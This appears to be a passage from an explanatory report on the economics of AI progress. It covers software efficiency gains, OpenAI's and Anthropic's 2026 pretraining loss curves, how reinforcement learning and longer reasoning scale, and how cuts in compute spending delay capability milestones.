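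A leading developer has no stronger model to learn from and can afford only a few full-size runs, so a software progress rate of two- to fourfold a year is a better guide to the price of the next step. The much faster rates describe how soon others can repeat that step. Using a 60-fold rate for the frontier would make compute look almost irrelevant.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

Some software techniques give different gains in small and large training runs, but the effective compute measure uses a single software multiplier for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold historical gain and found that most of it was missing at small scale.

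The experiments changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or the way the network keeps track of word order. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, gave 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. Innovations outside the experiments added less than another tenfold, so the total was below 100-fold.

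The older type of network, called an LSTM, reads text one token at a time. Its disadvantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly easy loss target, it needed 7.9 times the compute of a Transformer, and for a harder target it needed 29 times. An exponent can produce this pattern. If the old method's reducible loss falls as C^−κ₁ and the new one's as C^−κ₂, the compute-equivalent gain is

gain = constant × C^(1 − κ₁/κ₂)

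If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If κ₁ is 80% of κ₂, the gain grows as C^0.2, so every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.5.

The experiments and published estimates, extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, account for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM. Moving to Transformers contributes 352-fold, and switching from the 2020 to the 2022 recipe for dividing compute between parameters and text contributes another 3.7-fold. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, but the direction of the effect is visible in the measured range.

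This makes any yearly rate of software progress depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. If everyone had adopted Transformers in 2017, discovered nothing afterwards, and kept increasing compute, efficiency would have improved every year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to the 2017 Transformer.

In practice, companies probably compare their new methods with recent ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this keeps the distortion small. In a made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company records about a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a model with the 2026 methods at the old 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 ×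 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

In that example, about three-quarters of the recorded progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, would still occur without any growth in compute. The true fraction is unknown, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data needed to determine it.

With scale-dependent methods, a developer that cuts its spending on compute also gets less from its software. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, improve efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. If the gain follows a straight line between those points on logarithmic axes, halving a 10²⁵ FLOP run reduces the gain from 4 to 3.7, and effective compute falls by 54% rather than 50%. Cutting compute by 90% reduces effective compute by 92%.

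The extra loss is small for one technique but adds up over many. A developer recovers it if its compute grows back to the old scale. If compute stays flat for years, techniques that help only in larger runs never become useful.

Some gains may instead shrink as models grow. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of training text matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor material. A very large model can absorb text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave so little text that training has to repeat it dozens of times. They also point out that much research on network design aimed to prevent large runs from failing. That research mainly made more compute usable, a benefit that an efficiency measurement at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't capture.

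### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders could only infer from benchmarks how much leading companies' base models (pretrained models, before reinforcement learning) had improved. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposed that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards, and acknowledged that the figures would also help competitors.

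*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports model losses, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

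Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the model with a loss of 0.76. OpenAI's losses are lower than those in the 2022 scaling law partly because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

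The slower line includes a long pause. Most of the early improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the rapid fall in loss in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with GPT-4.5.

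Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a loss curve that also falls over time. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but stressed that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out much of what makes a model useful. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

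Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their absolute numbers can't be compared.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

Ordinary growth in compute and efficiency can't explain why the loss would start falling seven times as fast. On a fixed scaling curve, steady growth in effective compute lowers the loss by a little less each year, so a sevenfold speedup would require effective compute to grow more than seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If it had been growing 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, it would now have to grow by more than eight orders of magnitude a year, which no developer could manage. OpenAI's base models must have been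 improving unusually slowly before 2026, unless the chart is misleading or the scaling curve changed.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a slow start followed by a rush as the default explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. It then solved the problems with large runs and applied the accumulated improvements and compute all at once. This timing fits the way OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Later runs could then use the spare compute in stages. gw presents this as the account that other explanations should have to beat, not as a certainty.

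The average over the whole period also looks unremarkable. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or between 0.05 and 0.06 a year. That is more than twice METR's slow rate but little more than a third of its fast one. If a backlog caused the jump, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if research has become faster, the steep decline should continue. With less than a year of data after the break, we can't yet tell which explanation is right.

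The backlog explanation includes both more compute and better algorithms, but their shares are unknown. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, thought efficiency gains were a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research. OpenAI's chart can't confirm this because its horizontal axis shows release dates rather than FLOP.

AI systems may also have helped to find the improvements. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes METR's guess that AI was the main reason progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute. However, the break in loss is clearer for OpenAI than for Anthropic. One would expect the opposite if AI assistance were the main cause of both breaks and Anthropic had benefited most from it.

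The chart could also be partly an artefact. Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Another possible problem is that OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens covered 10% more text on average, equally good predictions would give a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.91. Without a correction, this difference could hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The tokenizer change would make the years before 2026 look too flat, but it could not cause the fall during 2026.

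Newer models may predict OpenAI's code better because their training data contains more code, with less improvement on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against this. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his results barely depended on which he used. The test didn't include OpenAI's models, so it doesn't rule out that they improved more on code than on other text.

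Delayed gains are the explanation that covers the most evidence with the fewest assumptions. They account for the flat years, the timing of the break and the weaker change at Anthropic, which had no comparable pause. Some measurement error could still exaggerate the sevenfold figure.

### Why capability scores show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index departed from its trend when OpenAI's loss suddenly fell. If better base models make better products, the fall should have shown up in those scores.

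On 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible reason, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use extra output, such as a long stretch of reasoning before an answer. Both indices let models largely choose how much output to produce. A company can therefore raise its scores by training models to use more output well, even when its base models barely improve. If OpenAI relied more on this at some times and more on pretraining at others, its scores could rise steadily even though its loss did not fall steadily.

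Earlier capability trends fit the idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a jump in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that these models then improved two to three times as fast as others. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. The acceleration appeared in the ECI, in time horizons and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in an index based on WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A test that limits how much models can do with extra effort might show a smaller gain from reasoning. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration would have been hard to detect.

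The timing also varied by company. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist observed that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An industry-wide trend can make several such changes look like one.

Ivanov estimated how much capability can improve without a change in loss. His fit predicts a model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly rise of the best open-weight models. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, pretraining loss tracks only part of progress, and a change in the slope of the loss should produce a smaller change in the ECI.

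METR published its explanation as a research note, with less review than its full reports, and it remains a hypothesis. One test would be to give old and new OpenAI models the same small output limit. If the hypothesis is right, the scores should show a clearer break in 2026.

### What the curves can show about returns to compute

OpenAI's figures show that its base models had not reached a floor by 2026, but not how much compute each improvement took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wished the plot had training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

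Suppose the reducible loss on OpenAI's code follows the corrected 2022 exponent of 0.178. The increase in effective compute needed to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 then depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody outside OpenAI can estimate well.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 41 times |
| 0.65 | 125 times |

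These multiples are all small for more than three years of progress. At 15-fold a year, effective compute would have risen more than 10,000-fold since GPT-4. Either OpenAI put much less of that growth into its base models, as the GPT-5 generation suggests, or the exponent for this code is lower than 0.178.

Even if the multiple were known, it would be unclear how much of it came from compute and how much from software. A 41-fold increase in effective compute could come from 41 times the compute with unchanged methods, or from five times the compute with methods about eight times as efficient. On the same chips, the first would cost a developer roughly eight times as much as the second, yet both would appear at the same point on OpenAI's chart. Measuring the returns to compute would require several models trained with the same methods at different scales, with the FLOP disclosed for each.

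## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can now make a model more capable by putting more compute into pretraining, reinforcement learning, or longer reasoning at the time of use. The same tenfold increase in compute seems to improve capability by a different amount in each.

### The o1 charts

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. One showed accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute o1 used to answer. Both lines were nearly straight on a logarithmic compute axis. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, worked out that each chart covers about two orders of magnitude. Over that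 range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%.

A straight line of this kind is easy to get. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought, Ord compares o1 with the repeated-sampling experiments. In those experiments, keeping the best of many answers gave a similar line over the same range on most of the five benchmarks.

Simple probability explains much of this. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is

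1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, the chance of solving a problem is 20% with 22 tries and 80% with 160, an increase in compute of about sevenfold. But a benchmark mixes problems that the model solves half the time with others it solves once in a thousand tries. The chances of solving these problems rise at different amounts of compute, so the overall score rises gradually over a wider range.

Ord concludes that we can't tell from the shape of o1's curve whether o1 does better than brute force. He guesses that it does, since otherwise it would hardly have taken so long to develop. Repeated sampling also works only where it is easy to recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program's tests.

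A steeper line or a higher plateau would be better evidence of progress. Ord's example of a steeper line is alpha-beta pruning, a method that lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its choice. The compute required still grows exponentially, but the exponent halves, so the slope on a logarithmic axis doubles. Ord considers it a smaller achievement to only move the line to the left, which reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor.

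Near the top of a benchmark, a tenfold increase in compute can add little to a model's score, as OpenAI's o3 shows. François Chollet, whom Willison (2024) quotes, reported that o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, or about five points per tenfold increase. Ord expected the cost of that higher score to fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman measured for prices, it would take less than three.

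### What reinforcement learning buys

The reinforcement-learning line in the o1 charts is about half as steep as the reasoning line. A hundredfold increase in training compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, so Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew by four orders of magnitude, from the early training of o1 to the end of o3's training.

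To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses estimates from Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold improves performance about as much as increasing training compute 100-fold. Each early GPT model used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before it.

| Use of compute | Increase that takes AIME accuracy from 20% to 80% | Increase worth one GPT generation |
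|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | – | 100-fold |
| Longer reasoning | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Ord's explanation for the last row is how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the text supplies a correct answer at every token. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens and then find out only whether the result was right. If it succeeds with probability p, the information in that result, measured in bits, is

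H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, when the success rate is 50%, and only 0.08 bits when the rate is 1%. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, applies this idea to software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, which o3 completed half the time. Ord guesses that o3 wrote a million tokens per attempt, in which case training on such tasks would yield at most one bit per million tokens.

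The table's figure of a million is much less certain than the direction of the effect. It comes from one company's unlabelled charts of one mathematics competition, combined with an exchange rate that Jones measured on a board game. Small errors in these estimates also change the result a lot, because the estimates multiply in the exponent. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as longer reasoning, rather than twice as many, a GPT generation would take about 30,000 times the compute instead of a million.

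OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that reinforcement learning shows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. This is compatible with the shallow slope Ord estimated, since performance would still improve with more compute. OpenAI increased both training compute and reasoning by an order of magnitude for o3, so the improvement over o1 doesn't show the separate effect of either.

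Readers of Ord's essay raised other objections. One, Peter, argued that inference compute can turn into training compute, because a developer can let a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them more directly. Peter also pointed out that public comparisons usually vary the base model, the later training and the test settings all at once. Another reader, MattJ, expected companies to find far more efficient methods. Yarrow Bouchard replied that nobody can say whether that will take two years or two hundred.

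Ord's wider conclusion, that longer reasoning was the only kind of scaling left, also assumed that pretraining had stalled. That part of the argument has not held up. Cotra and Denain reported that the loss of OpenAI's base models began falling about seven times as fast in early 2026.

### Curves with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public measurements, from experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the basic set-up, a model gets 48 mathematics problems at a time and writes 16 solutions to each. A checker marks every solution, and training makes those that scored above the average for their problem more likely. If all 16 solutions to a problem are right, or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from it.

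They describe the share of problems solved, R, with an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times the compute.

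For their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. The score closely followed the prediction. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of training on a larger model, and the score again followed the prediction when they extended the run to 45,000. Based on three repeats of a smaller run, the margin of error on A was about 0.02.

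These predictions are good, but they only cover doubling or tripling a run, a much smaller step than the tenfold one from o1 to o3. The main test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, although scores on AIME rose too.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led at small scale had lower ceilings and fell behind later, so a small trial can pick the wrong method. Longer solutions and larger batches slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger model also raised the ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The larger model's result is a problem for any fixed exchange rate like Ord's, because each hour of reinforcement learning improves performance more when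 the base model is better.

In one set of runs, B was about 2, so most of the possible gain came within a fourfold increase in compute. Ord's 10,000-fold increase would correspond to a B of about 0.3. The tests and models differ, but both numbers could hold if a frontier developer keeps raising the ceiling with harder problems, better recipes and longer reasoning. Several short S-curves would then join into one long line, much as the curves for successive benchmarks do.

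A curve with a ceiling and a straight line look alike over a short range. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to two training runs on a 14-billion-parameter model and could barely tell them apart. They then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

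Cheng and colleagues also found that after reinforcement learning, the model used fewer different approaches to each question, averaging 2.7 instead of 3.2 in a small sample of answers. It often solved more problems than the original model on the first try but fewer when given 1,024 tries. On those tests, the training mostly helped the model solve in one try problems that had previously taken it many. But on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%.

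### Why the early steps were cheap

Scaling up reinforcement learning can be worthwhile even if performance improves slowly with compute, as long as the starting amount is small enough. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes one, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds only nine units to the total of 101.

| Reinforcement learning, before and after | Total training compute, before and after | Increase in the total |
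|---|---|---|
| 1 → 10 | 101 → 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 10 → 100 | 110 → 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 100 → 1,000 | 200 → 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000 → 10,000 | 1,100 → 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

Each row is a tenfold increase in compute and, on a logarithmic curve, brings the same gain, but the third increase takes 100 times as much compute as the first.

Leading developers quickly moved past the stage when reinforcement learning added little to the cost of training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI puts the figure for o3 at about 10% of pretraining compute. xAI's chart at the launch of Grok 4 suggested 100%, but it had no numbers on it, and Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 100%. Ord estimated in October 2025 that the industry had increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the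 cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply nearly all of that cost by the same factor.

A developer would stop well before that. Suppose capability rises by a points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute and by b points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The best way to split a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning is then in the ratio a to b. In Ord's figures, a is three times b, so reinforcement learning should get a quarter of the training budget. Beyond that share, an extra dollar raises capability more if it is spent on pretraining. Reinforcement learning therefore gives a one-time boost while its share rises from almost nothing to a quarter. After that, spending on both grows together, and each tenfold increase in the total budget adds a + b points, a third more than pretraining alone.

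The sum treats the two gains as independent, but Khatri and colleagues' results with the larger model suggest they are not, so the quarter is only a rough guide. Even so, the boost has to end once the share stops rising.

### Paying once or paying on every use

A developer pays for reinforcement learning once per model, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord attributes most of the improvement in early reasoning models to longer reasoning. He estimates that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of a model, while the best results needed around 30 times as many tokens per answer.

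He estimates that ten times the reinforcement learning helps about as much as reasoning with three times the tokens. Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on pretraining and $10 million on reinforcement learning, and spends $1 billion a year running the model. Scaling up reinforcement learning tenfold costs a further $90 million once, while tripling the tokens adds $2 billion a year, so the extra training pays for itself in just over two weeks. If the developer has already spent $1 billion on reinforcement learning, the same tenfold increase costs $9 billion and takes four and a half years to pay off. The model would be long out of date by then, so longer reasoning is cheaper.

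Users can also save longer reasoning for questions that need it, and the developer can charge for it. But a larger customer base doesn't spread the cost of reasoning as it does the cost of training. In a comment on Ord's essay, titotal doubted that a translation agency would pay four times as much for half as many errors if a person still had to check the result.

Because of this difference, a benchmark score can hide much of what a capability costs. Two models that cost the same to train and score the same may differ thirtyfold in cost per answer.

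### GPT-4o and o3

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal pretraining losses, but their ECI scores are 127 and 149. This 22-point gap shows how much reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can add. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The Llama models gained 8 to 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that rate, gaining 22 points through pretraining alone would have taken about 30 to 560 times the pretraining compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for o3 is right, reinforcement learning added only about 10% to its training compute.

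OpenAI hasn't published how its models derive from one another. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that the company made its reasoning models by further training base models such as GPT-4o. The equal losses fit that guess, but they don't rule out other differences between the two models. The score of 149 also includes the benefit of longer reasoning, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

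The gap is slightly smaller in an earlier version of the index. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 128, o1-preview 135, o1 142 and o3 147. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI greatly increased pretraining instead, scored 137. For a while, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning gave much larger gains per dollar than more pretraining did.

If GPT-4o and o3 had similar base models, o3 would sit almost directly above GPT-4o on a chart with only pretraining compute on the horizontal axis. A researcher who fits a trend to such a chart must either attribute the difference to better software or overestimate the returns to pretraining. For example, suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points of capability, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds 3.3. If pretraining grows tenfold while reinforcement learning grows a thousandfold, capability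 rises by about 20 points, and pretraining appears to have twice its actual effect. A forecast based on that trend will be too high once reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than everything else. If pretraining and reinforcement learning then both grow tenfold, capability rises by only about 13 points.

### The acceleration of 2024

Progress on the ECI sped up at about the time developers began to use these methods. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before the breakpoint and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the speedup is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. At the Llama rates, the extra seven points a year are equivalent to a further three- to eightfold increase in pretraining compute each year.

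The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, and the 90% interval ended in August 2024, also before the release. This does not rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the two lines had to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the steeper line would have to start climbing before they arrived. Epoch AI did find such a jump in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, where separate trends for reasoning and other models predicted new scores best.

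In that report, Epoch AI is cautious about what caused the acceleration, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute within the same few months, and the data can't separate their effects. The three measures that showed faster progress also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress in work that is harder to grade may not have accelerated as much.

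Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, later than OpenAI's. Many people attribute that change to AI coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may be the same shift to reinforcement learning, a year later.

If a rising share of reinforcement learning were the whole explanation, growth should slow again once that share levels off. nostalgebraist found no such slowdown in the overall trend by November 2026. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or better methods and renewed gains from pretraining were sustaining the growth instead.

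## How a spending cut becomes a delay

When a developer's compute drops and then resumes its old growth rate, every later model is delayed by the time compute takes to return to its level before the drop. That time is easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide which growth rate applies, what else slows down along with compute, and how much compute a cut in dollars removes. The delays that follow are calculated from stated assumptions, not observed at a developer that cut its spending.

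### A one-off cut

Suppose capability S rises with the logarithm of effective compute E:

S = a + b log₁₀ E

Effective compute starts at E₀ and grows G-fold a year, with G now covering compute and software together. A milestone at a given capability requires a fixed amount of effective compute, E*. The developer reaches it after

t = ln(E*/E₀) / ln G years

A one-off cut removes a fraction x of the compute at the start, and growth then resumes at the old rate. Replacing E₀ with (1 − x)E₀ and subtracting the original time gives

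delay = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln G years

The delay does not depend on b, the gain per tenfold increase, or on the distance to the milestone. The cut therefore delays a milestone one year away and a milestone ten years away by the same amount.

| Yearly growth | 20% cut | 50% cut | 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (G = 5) | 1.7 months | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| Compute and threefold software progress (G = 15) | 1.0 months | 3.1 months | 10 months |

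The 15-fold case assumes that software keeps improving threefold a year as if nothing had happened. That is optimistic, because the experiments behind better methods also need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe the link with an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) X^λ

A is the efficiency of software and X is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as software improves, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. If X grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

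In this model, halving all compute causes a delay of 3.1 months at first, because the developer keeps the methods it already has. The delay eventually grows to 5.2 months, the same as for compute alone. Compute drives all progress in the model, so software eventually falls as far behind as compute does.

The speed of that change depends on λ. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, uses one-half for a similar exponent. In that model, research pace only doubles when research compute quadruples, and halving the compute slows research by 29%. If λ is one-half and compute grows fivefold a year, software moves halfway to its new, lower path in about ten months. Ignoring the effect of a 50% cut on software therefore causes an error of about two months at most.

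Techniques that work better in large training runs slightly lengthen the delay, because a smaller run benefits less from them. In Davidson's hypothetical mixture-of-experts example, halving the size of a run reduced effective compute by 54% rather than 50%. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the delay is 3.4 months instead of 3.1.

### How much the growth rate matters

The compute-only delays use Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year. The rate of software progress is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year, while *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates about threefold.

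Ho and colleagues divided the yearly capability gain that compute did not explain (0.297 units) by the gain from compute (0.168) and took the exponential, which gave a central estimate of sixfold. When they used the Llama families separately, the estimates ranged from no progress to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which counts reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

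The next table combines these software rates with fivefold growth in compute, again assuming that the cut doesn't slow software.

| Software progress per year | G | 20% cut | 50% cut | 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 12.0 months |
| 3-fold | 15 | 1.0 months | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 6-fold | 30 | 0.8 months | 2.4 months | 8.1 months |
| 10-fold | 50 | 0.7 months | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
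| 50-fold | 250 | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 5.0 months |

The delay depends on the logarithm of G, so large errors in the software rate change it only modestly. The fastest rate in the table is 25 times the slowest, but the delay changes by a factor of 2.4. If software progress depends wholly on compute, its rate makes no difference in the long run, and a 50% spending cut causes a delay of 5.2 months in every row.

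Compute growth may be harder to sustain than the table assumes. Part of the fivefold annual growth has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of runs has grown 1.4-fold a year and could reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year.

Growth in the supply of new chips has also slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If a developer's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, a 50% cut would delay it by 9.1 months counting compute alone, or by 4.1 months counting threefold software progress a year as well.

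Dividing the benchmark points lost to a cut by the points normally gained in a year also gives the delay, and this check needs no estimate of software progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. The Llama models gained 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, so halving compute would lower the score by 2.4 to 4.5 points, or 2.1 to 3.9 months of progress.

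This range includes the 3.1 months from the formula, but unlike the formula, it depends on the gain per tenfold increase in compute. That gain matters unless we already know how fast effective compute grows. Researchers who infer software progress from benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues did, need the gain to estimate G. If today's frontier models gain less from compute than the Llama models did, the delay is shorter than this check suggests.

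### A lasting cut in growth

After a growth cut, a developer falls further behind every year. If a milestone is D orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and yearly growth falls from G-fold to H-fold,

delay = D/log₁₀ H − D/log₁₀ G years

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer reaches a milestone three orders of magnitude away in 2.6 years. If the developer freezes its spending on compute, better chips still provide 1.4 times as much compute each year for the same money, and software still improves threefold, so effective compute grows 4.2-fold a year. The milestone then takes 4.8 years, a delay of 2.3 years. The same freeze delays a milestone one order of magnitude away by nine months, and a milestone two orders away by 18 months.

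The delay is much longer if software slows too. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, software growth eventually becomes proportional to compute growth. Growth of 1.4-fold is about a fifth of fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale, so software would improve only 1.26-fold a year and the milestone would take about 12 years.

The appendix also includes a version in which researchers' labour contributes to software progress. If experiments and labour had contributed equally in the past, and the supply of labour kept growing at its old rate, reaching the milestone would take 6.9 years. The table compares these cases at the 1.4-fold hardware rate and at Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 1.49-fold.

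| After spending freezes | Years to the milestone, chips improving 1.4-fold | Years to the milestone, chips improving 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Software progress continues at threefold a year | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Half of software progress slows with compute | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| All software progress slows with compute | 12.2 | 10.3 |

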